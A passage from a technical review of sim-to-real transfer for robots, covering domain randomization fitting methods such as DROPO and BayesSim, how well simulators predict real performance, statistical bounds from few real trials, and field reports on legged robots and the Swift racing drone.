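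In the *BayesSim* experiments, the "real" recordings came from a simulator with known settings, so the "real" world lay inside the simulated range by construction. Ramos and colleagues found that fitting the distribution of simulator settings to these recordings mattered most when the robot could not correct its mistakes. A simulated arm that had one attempt at sliding a puck to a target did badly after training over a wide range of frictions and much better after training on the fitted distribution. When the arm could keep pushing the puck, training over the wide range worked very well.

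Bayes' rule divides a total probability of one among the simulator's settings, leaving none for the possibility that all of them are wrong. It therefore gives an answer even for a recording that no setting could have produced.

DROPO, which Tiboni worked on before DORAEMON, starts from a fixed set of recordings, such as a person guiding the arm by hand. It draws a batch of simulator settings from the current distribution, replays each recorded action under every setting, and calculates the mean and spread of the resulting states at each step. It then adjusts the distribution to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, which is the fitting rule that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses. Tiboni and colleagues explicitly assume that each real observation comes from the distribution of simulated ones, so the method in effect assumes the sampling claim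 and chooses the distribution that makes it most plausible.

DROPO also has an allowance for sensor noise, which the engineer has to choose. If the allowance is too small, DROPO widens the distribution to account for the noise. If it is too large, the distribution shrinks almost to a single setting.

Tiboni and colleagues tested the methods on a real arm that had to push a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. All the methods used one recording of about 13 seconds. DROID, an earlier method, looks for the simulator setting that best reproduces the recorded motion. The table gives the centre of each fitted distribution.

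| | Mass (kg) | Sideways friction | Forward friction | Sideways offset of the centre of mass (cm) | Forward offset of the centre of mass (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range set by the researchers | 0.08 to 2 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.2 to 2 | −3.2 to 3.2 | −3.2 to 3.2 |
| DROPO | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| DROID | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.67 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| BayesSim with a neural network | 1.55 | 3.89 | 0.96 | −32 | −24 |

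DROPO and DROID put the centre of mass on opposite sides of the box, yet both fitted distributions were extremely narrow, with DROPO's standard deviations below 3% of the fitted values. A narrow fitted distribution therefore doesn't show that the answer is right. DROPO's forward offset also ended at the edge of its permitted range. Such a result is usually worth checking, because the true value may lie beyond the edge, or the parameter may be compensating for something else.

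BayesSim estimated a centre of mass well outside the box, which is physically impossible. Tiboni and colleagues think this is because the network was trained only on simulated runs, none of which resembled the real recording. They also had to adapt BayesSim to hand-guided recordings, for which it was not designed.

The policies trained with DROPO still pushed the box closest to its target, at best to within 2 centimetres. Another real task was to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a chosen point. There, DROPO and DROID did about equally well, and both clearly beat uniform randomization. These results support the transfer claim. Fitting seems to help transfer even when the fitted numbers are doubtful.

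### How a fit can hide a missing effect

Suppose the gears in a robot's joint have play, so that the joint always trails its motor by 0.02 radians, or about one degree, in whichever direction it moves. The simulator has no play. It does have damping, which makes the joint trail by an amount proportional to its speed:

trailing angle = (damping ÷ motor stiffness) × speed.

In this simplified example, the real joint has play but no damping, and the moments when it reverses are left out. An engineer logs steady movements at 1 radian per second and fits the simulator's damping to them. If the fitted damping divided by stiffness is 0.02 seconds, the simulated joint trails by exactly 0.02 radians, the same as the real joint. The fit has reproduced the lag caused by play by adding damping that the real joint doesn't have.

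The error appears at other speeds. For a hand half a metre from the joint, the position errors are:

| Joint speed (radians per second) | Real error | Simulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 mm | 1 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 3 | 10 mm | 30 mm |

A policy trained in this simulator learns that slow movements are accurate, so it might slow down to insert a plug and then miss by a centimetre. Randomizing the damping between half and twice the fitted value does not help, because the simulated error at the slow speed still ranges only from 0.5 to 2 millimetres.

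If the log includes all three speeds, no single damping value fits it, and the replay test reveals the mismatch. DROPO scores each recorded step separately, so it would instead widen the damping distribution until it covered both the high values that fit the slow steps and the low values that fit the fast ones. Each step would then resemble some simulated world, but the inclusion claim requires a single simulated world that resembles the whole log, and none would.

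Tiboni and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation with a one-legged hopping robot. When the torso mass was right, DROPO had recovered the masses of all four body parts almost exactly. They then made the torso 1 kilogram too light and held it fixed while DROPO fitted the other three masses. DROPO made two of those parts heavier, by 0.78 and 0.47 kilograms, and the third 0.70 kilograms lighter. Despite these errors, a policy trained on the fitted distribution did nearly as well in the correct simulator as a policy trained in that simulator.

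With the correct torso, the spread of the distribution shrank almost to zero, and with the wrong one the standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.8 kilograms. A robot has only one set of masses, so if the distribution fitted to its recordings stays wide, the simulator may be missing something. Allowing too little for sensor noise also keeps the distribution wide, and allowing too much hides this warning sign.

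The theorem in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* offers no protection here, because the inclusion claim is one of its premises.

### Looking for unfamiliar observations

In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich and colleagues used real data to choose between trained policies, giving each policy two scores. They reasoned that if the real world is just another training world, real camera images should not be unusual inputs for the policy's network.

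- The simulated score is the policy's performance over 2,000 episodes in simulated worlds that it had not trained in.
- The familiarity score measures how much real images resemble training images inside the network. The researchers run the policy in its own training worlds and record the activity of one layer of the network. They fit a probability model to this activity, a mixture of several normal distributions. Then they feed the network a fixed set of real images and calculate how probable the resulting activity is under the model.

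They rescale both scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then multiply them, so a policy needs to do well on both. They use the same real images for every policy, and the robot doesn't have to run any of the candidates.

The task was to pick up a 4-centimetre cube using a fixed camera. To find out which of the 60 policies were best, the researchers gave each one 49 grasp attempts on the real arm and then repeated all the trials, which took about 130 hours of robot time. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92%, with an average of about 30%. The researchers compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the two rounds of real trials was 0.97, so the real ranking was reliable.

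The combined score needed only 100 real images. The researchers tried 225 versions of the method, with different network layers, probability models, types of simulated test and measures of performance. The combined score ranked the policies better than the simulated score alone in 87% of versions and better than the familiarity score alone in 86%. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 225 versions used the same 60 policies and real trials.

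The images helped most when the simulated test worlds were not randomized. In those worlds, adding the familiarity score raised the correlation by 53% on average, compared with 8% with mild randomization and 5% with heavy randomization.

The familiarity score is also not a test of the inclusion claim that inspired it, because it depends on the network as well as the images. A network that has learned to ignore everything except the cube may score a real photograph as familiar even though the renderer could never have produced it, and two networks trained on the same randomization distribution can score the same photograph differently. Leibovich and colleagues varied only the appearance of the scene and left physics to future work, and a still image of a cube contains very little information about its friction.

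### Comparing simulated and real scores

A more direct check is to run the same policies in simulation and on the robot and compare the scores, as OpenAI did with its robot hands. Since 2025, many groups have done this, mostly to see whether simulation can replace expensive real tests. Their simulators are usually reconstructions of a particular real scene or neural networks that generate video of what would happen next. These studies therefore test whether a simulator predicts real scores, not whether a randomization distribution contains the real world.

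A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated attempts and in 60%, 75% and 90% of real ones. The ranking is correct, and Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 1. But the simulated success rates are 40 to 50 percentage points too low. Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes as the average size of the largest real performance gap among the policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. It is zero when every pair is in the right order.

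In the most favourable studies, the simulated and real success rates themselves agree. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between them over three tasks, with the points close to the line where the two are equal.

More often, simulators predict how policies rank better than they predict success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, with one exception, but the comparison between policies still held. The robot-hand simulators, by contrast, had greatly overestimated real performance. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict how Google's robot policies cope with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar objects to handle. The predictions followed the real results closely for backgrounds and distractors. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did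 badly, so their results differed little. For the strongest policy, according to the overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, but the model underestimated absolute success.

The highest correlations come from comparisons with RoboArena, a shared set of real-world robot tests. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned video simulator, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 against 752 real picking tasks. *MolmoSpaces* had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and the correlation there was less certain.

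High correlations are easier to get when the policies differ widely. Almost any reasonable simulator can separate a policy that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Engineers often have to choose between two good candidates, which is harder.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators on equal terms. It tested five recent vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

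| Simulator | Spearman correlation with the real ranking, averaged over the kinds of change | Lowest and highest for one kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.60 and 0.90 |

When the appearance of the scene changed, VLA-Arena ranked the best real policy fourth out of five. A single ranking of only five policies is weak evidence, because a simulator that ordered them at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ranking about 12% of the time. The real ranking was uncertain too, since each policy had only five real attempts per task and kind of change. REALM came closest to reproducing the real pattern of weaknesses, in which new objects hurt performance the most and changes of appearance the least. Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to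 0.88, although too much of this training can make the simulated scores less informative.

Most of the policies in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator later used to test them. The good correlations from 2025 and 2026 may therefore not hold for policies trained by reinforcement learning in randomized simulators, such as OpenAI's hand policies, whose simulated scores poorly predicted their real ranking.

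### A valid interval from a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues avoid the question of whether the simulator is right. Their estimate, introduced earlier, is the average simulated score over twins of real situations plus a correction from a few paired trials.

The simulator's errors cancel out of this estimate. Let R be the policy's true average score in reality and S its average score in the twins. The simulated runs estimate S and the pairs estimate R − S, so their sum estimates R, whatever S is. If a broken simulator scored every run as a success, the simulated average would be 1, the correction would be the real average minus 1, and the sum would be the real average. The simulation would not have improved the estimate or biased it.

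The interval is valid because of the real trials, and the simulator affects only the interval's width. The method requires the tested situations to be a random sample of the situations the robot will work in, and the pairs to be a random subset of that sample. It doesn't require any setting of the simulator to reproduce reality.

The width depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from case to case. In three pick-and-place experiments, Badithela and colleagues used 60 pairs at a time and gave partial credit, so scores run from 0 to 1.

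| Policy and conditions | Correlation between paired scores | Real average | Average in the twins | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, tested on many | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

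In the first two rows, the differences vary less than the real scores do, so simulation helps. For the policy in the first row, 700 extra simulated tests narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. In the last row, adding simulations did not narrow the interval, even though the simulated average is only 5 points from the real one. The simulated results did not predict which cases the robot would get wrong, so the differences varied more than the real scores.

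Even in the good cases, more simulation helps only up to a point. Badithela and colleagues tried up to 50,000 simulated tests, and the width levelled off at a value that depends on the 60 real trials. They consider this desirable because it prevents false confidence.

The theory requires the extra simulated cases to be twins of situations drawn from the same source as the real ones, but the laboratory had only about 120 real objects, so in their experiments the extra simulated objects came from a library of more than 2,100 computer models. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the twins and 0.77 on the library objects. Adding the correction gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the real average on the laboratory's objects was 0.83. Some of that gap may be chance, but it may also mean that the library objects are harder. In that case, the interval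 is valid only for a robot that will meet objects like those in the library, so the method again depends on an assumption about sampling, this time of objects.

Engineers also like to check results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators and real trials to keep the interval valid whenever testing stops. So far they have demonstrated the method on synthetic examples.

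## Reports of robots meeting conditions the simulator left out

Replaying recorded actions can reveal a simulator's errors, but only running the robot shows how much they matter. Engineers' accounts of this are scattered, and many are only a sentence or two in a paper about something else. Some describe robots that failed because the simulated worlds left something out, and others describe robots that walked through mud and snow after training only on hard ground.

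### How reality falls outside the envelope

The simplest case is a parameter that the designer varied, but not far enough. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a possible example with a four-legged robot. The team trained one policy with a penalty for using energy and one without. The policy without the penalty mastered harder terrain in simulation. On the real robot, it walked on flat ground in all five trials but failed all five attempts at a course with 10- and 20-centimetre obstacles and a downward ramp.

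The team then added a 20-millisecond control delay in simulation. The fragile policy's typical speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the other policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26. Without the delay, the fragile policy had the slightly smaller error, so its simulated score did not indicate its fragility. If the real delay was longer than those in training, a wider range of delays might have prevented the failures, but the experiment does not establish that delay caused them.

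A policy can still work when a real value falls outside the range used in training. When OpenAI's robot hand used cameras to locate its block, the average position error was 9.3 millimetres on real images and 3.1 on simulated ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that the real error was larger than the noise they had added during training, but the policy still did almost as well as with motion capture.

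A property that nobody varied is harder to notice, because it may not matter until the task changes. The same team briefly tried the hand with a sphere, and it managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this was perhaps because they had not randomized any of the simulator's parameters for rolling, which hardly matter for a block. If so, the remedy is to randomize those parameters too. But they also suggest that a rolling object may be more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand, such as screw holes, and the simulated hand had no screw holes.

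This second explanation involves physics that the simulator lacked. The screw holes caused trouble with other objects too, because the objects' edges sometimes caught in them and the hand got stuck. The simulator also turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated soft surfaces as rigid.

Irpan, who works on robot learning, argued in a 2019 blog post about the Rubik's cube project that varying a simulator's parameters can't make up for physics it leaves out. For example, if a simulator has no electromagnetic forces, varying friction and mass, however widely, will never make two simulated magnets move like real ones. Irpan wrote that many of the best results with domain randomization came from vision tasks, where the physics either didn't matter or was easy to simulate. The hand projects also needed a good deal of calibration, including 264 fitted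 parameter values in 2018 alone.

*Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid project, shows that a simulator can completely hide an error of this kind. The team compared its full method with a version without the part meant to keep the robot's feet off edges. In the table, landing area measures how much of the foot lands on solid ground.

| Terrain | Training | Landing area | Simulated success | Real success |
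|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | Full method | 0.77 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No edge protection | 0.68 | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Full method | 0.67 | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No edge protection | 0.50 | 99.82% | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Full method | 0.84 | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No edge protection | 0.21 | 99.94% | 3 of 10 |

The two versions are almost indistinguishable in simulation, but on the real robot the full method succeeded in 28 of 30 trials and the unprotected version in 17. At the gap, the unprotected version landed with about a fifth of its foot supported, which nearly always worked in simulation. A real foot can slip on an edge, and the team photographed the robot falling after it stepped on the edge of a stair. The simulator probably gives a foot on an edge a much firmer hold than it has in reality.

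An unlucky draw from the simulated worlds does not explain the result. Seven failures in ten trials imply a real failure rate of at least about 39%, at 95% confidence. The failure rate averaged across the simulated worlds is 0.06%, so at most one simulated world in 650 can have a rate that high.

The team responded by training the robot to place its feet away from edges, so that it seldom enters the situations the simulator gets wrong. Jakobi applied the same principle to an eight-legged robot in the 1990s.

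Simulators can also leave out sensor effects. *DPL* (2025), another humanoid project, reports eight stumbles in ten stair trials for a version of its policy trained without the last stage. It attributes these mainly to differences between simulated and real depth images, including delays and position errors.

Robots also change over time. The joint that bends OpenAI's robot hand up and down at the wrist broke most often, probably because it carries the most load. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that repairs often changed some aspect of the system, so they were in effect testing different policies on slightly different robots. With the camera system, it also helped to wipe debris from the hand off the block between trials.

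Before the 2019 experiments, the team extended the rubber on the fingertips for a better grip, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight and set the motors' torque limits by hand. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the robot and the simulator explain why the 2018 policy did so much worse when they ran it again. Most of the changes were improvements to the hand, so upgrades as well as wear can take a robot outside the simulated range. Wider ranges can allow for this, but the designer has to guess how the robot will change.

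Simulators can also treat linked properties as independent. In 2018, the program gave each of the hand's 20 motors a separate 50% chance per episode of acting 80 milliseconds late. Andrychowicz and colleagues list the network connection and the time the neural network takes to compute an action among the real causes of delay. Either would probably delay all the motors together. In simulation, all 20 are late in only about one episode in a million (0.5^20). This case is within the simulated range, so the inclusion claim still holds, but training almost never produces it and a random test would almost certainly miss it. The remedy is to draw one delay for the whole hand as well as one for each motor.

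A simulator's equations can also omit a link between joints, and then the real world falls outside the simulated range. The last two joints of each robot finger share a tendon. The 2018 simulator made both joints bend by about the same amount, but in the real hand the segment nearer the palm bends first. Varying each joint's stiffness and damping separately would not reliably produce that order. Akkaya and colleagues corrected this by adding a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger.

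### Robots that worked outside the envelope

Irpan's magnets suggest that a policy should fail wherever important physics is missing. A four-legged robot provided a striking counterexample a year later.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a walking policy for the ANYmal robot on simulated hills, steps and stairs, all perfectly rigid. They randomized friction, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensor readings. The policy used only measurements of the robot's joints and motion, without cameras.

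The real robot walked through mud, snow, moss, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. The simulator contained none of these, and simulators of the time could not represent most of them. In a forest, a conventional controller often failed on loose branches, vegetation and mud, while the learned policy never did. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying a 10-kilogram load, nearly a quarter of its own weight, although the team had never simulated a load.

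The policy could do this because it reacts to what the robot senses through its legs. On flat ground the robot lifts its front feet about 13 centimetres. When a foot hits the front of a 16.8-centimetre step, the policy lifts it as high as 22.5 centimetres on the next attempt. Nobody programmed this reflex, and it does not depend on what blocked the foot, so it probably also helps with a root or rubble.

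The policy uses the last two seconds of sensor readings. In simulation, policies with longer memories climbed higher steps, and under a sustained sideways push, the policy with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than one that used only the current readings.

Irpan's argument holds for prediction, since no setting of a rigid simulator predicts how mud moves. But a walking policy can succeed without predicting the mud if it detects that a foot has sunk and corrects the robot's balance in time. The robot usually has time to do this at less than half a metre per second. A gripper has no such chance to recover when a magnet pulls a part out of it.

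A defender of the inclusion claim could reply that the mud was within the range of simulated worlds. To a robot that senses only its own body, a foot sinking into mud may feel much like a foot stepping into a dip, and sticky mud may feel much like one of the random pushes from training. This may well be true of single footsteps, but the inclusion claim requires one simulated world that matches the whole walk, and here each footstep might match a different one. The reply also makes the claim depend on the robot's sensors, because mud and rock look different to a camera.

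Lee and colleagues conclude that "simulating the astonishing variety of the physical world may not be necessary". They used randomization, but they also simulated the motors with neural networks trained separately for each type of robot, so they modelled the robot's body much more carefully than the ground. They tested the importance of memory, of the training method and of gradually harder terrain, but not of randomization itself. The results are therefore strong evidence that the policy transfers but weaker evidence that randomization was the reason, especially as Xie and colleagues got another four-legged robot to walk without randomization.

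Walking outdoors after training in simulation was new in 2020, and humanoids now do it, usually with cameras. In *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid covered 1.3 kilometres in 40 minutes without a reset. It also crossed perforated grids, a slippery trolley and movable pallets that were not in its training. The robot in *DPL* stepped on a movable platform, also without having trained on one.

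In *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) combined standard randomization with a new way of reconstructing the ground from depth images. Their humanoid completed a 1.5-kilometre route over stairs, slopes, grass and uneven ground in one run, and it succeeded in 69 of 70 separate trials on seven kinds of terrain.

A robot can succeed on an unfamiliar course without leaving the range of conditions it was trained on. *HC2Robot* (2026) reports 20, 19 and 17 successes in 20 trials on three increasingly difficult courses. The courses combined stairs, gaps and slopes in arrangements the humanoid had not met in training, but the paper says they did not test new kinds of terrain. The results are evidence that a policy can combine what it has learned, though the individual stairs and gaps may all have been inside the training ranges.

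### A racing drone corrected with real flights

A robot moving at racing speed has much less time to recover when conditions differ from its training. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built a drone called Swift that flew at more than 100 kilometres per hour. At that speed, it travelled more than a metre in the 40 milliseconds it took to turn a sensor reading into an action. The team measured how the simulator differed from reality and added the difference to it, rather than randomizing the drone's physics in training.

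1. They trained a policy in simulation, which took 50 minutes on a workstation.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position.
3. They calculated the difference between the real and simulated accelerations at each recorded moment. The simulator then corrected its own accelerations by using the differences from the five most similar moments.
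4. They also compared the drone's own estimates of its position and speed with the true values. These estimates drift at high speed, partly because the camera images blur. A statistical model of the drift generated new random examples of it for training.
5. They continued training in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as before.

The fourth step is a form of randomization that uses a distribution fitted to measured errors. A second round of measurement and training brought almost no further improvement.

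Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with other methods, including a policy trained with randomized physics and observations. That policy completed the track in the idealized simulator, but could not finish a lap when they added realistic aerodynamics, realistic perception errors or both. Swift finished in every setting. The team concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real data. When they gave the other methods Swift's model of perception errors, all of them got further, but only Swift reliably completed the track. The result also depends on how well they chose the randomized policy's ranges. Two years later, Ferede and colleagues flew real racing drones successfully with modest randomization around fitted values.

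Swift raced against three human champions, including the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, and won 15 of 25 races. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The policy received no information about the opponent, so the four collisions with opponents came from something its training had left out entirely, and better measurements of the drone would not have prevented them.

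The corrections also fit one drone on one track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because the light has changed. They recommend training the vision system in more varied conditions, which is what domain randomization does. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash either, whereas human pilots can crash at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works.

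### What field reports leave out

The races provide a complete count of attempts and a cause for every loss, which most field reports lack. A long walk without a fall only limits how high the fall rate could be. If falls come at a constant average rate, T hours without one still allow up to 3/T falls per hour, at 95% confidence, just as n episodes without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 3/n. The table applies this formula to four reports, including *ReLoco* (2026), in which a humanoid walked and ran outdoors on randomly varied commands.

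| Report | Time without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four competition missions | 4 hours | 0.75 per hour |
| Yu and colleagues, outdoor route | 40 minutes | 4.5 per hour |
| *ReLoco*, outdoor walking and running | about 10 minutes | 18 per hour |
| *Hiking in the Wild*, continuous walk | 4 minutes | 45 per hour |

By distance, the 1.5-kilometre route of Sun and colleagues is compatible with up to two falls per kilometre.

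Even these limits assume that the team reported every attempt. A humanoid that falls once per kilometre on average has a 22% chance of completing 1.5 kilometres without a fall. If the team tries five times, the chance of at least one perfect run is 72%. A report of a single perfect run does not show how many attempts came before it, and researchers have a reason to publish their best run.

Separate trials can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. Sun and colleagues point out that success on isolated obstacles does not ensure stability on a long route. If their robot failed on one obstacle in 70, it would get past 50 similar obstacles in a row only about half the time.

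*RPL* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a humanoid had to cross a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones repeatedly in both directions, and a single misstep ended the trial. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, three of them with a 2-kilogram load. Sun and colleagues found no reported long-distance runs on hardware for two of the three earlier systems in their comparison.

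The recovery rate also depends on which trials count as attempts. In *ReLoco*, the team kicked the standing robot 47 times. After 34 kicks, it fell with the policy still active, and it got up every time. After five, it did not fall. After the other eight, the robot's hardware protection immediately cut off control. The recovery rate is therefore 34 out of 34, but the robot stayed up or got up again after only 39 of the 47 kicks. The smaller share is what matters to a customer whose robot gets knocked over.

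Some reports contain no counts. Lee and colleagues don't say how many forest trials their policy completed without failing, and Andrychowicz and colleagues don't say how many times they tried the sphere.

The teams also choose the conditions. An operator steered the robot of Sun and colleagues with a joystick and could in principle avoid ground that looked too difficult. The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* used specialized policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stop to switch between them. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy for flat terrain climbed stairs with steps up to 7 centimetres high at least 90% of the time, while a policy for rough terrain handled steps up to 23 centimetres at that rate. The team therefore used the rough-terrain policy on the stairs of its route and the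 flat-terrain policy elsewhere. This is sensible engineering, but a success rate obtained this way partly reflects people's knowledge of the route.

Lee and colleagues' competition missions avoid several of these problems. The organisers of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search underground spaces, set the course. The rules let operators control the robots remotely but not help them physically. The missions had a fixed length, and the policy drove two robots through all four without a failure. But the missions total four hours of walking in one urban underground setting, and the policy could not see cliffs. Lee and colleagues write that the robot will walk off a cliff if an operator commands it to.
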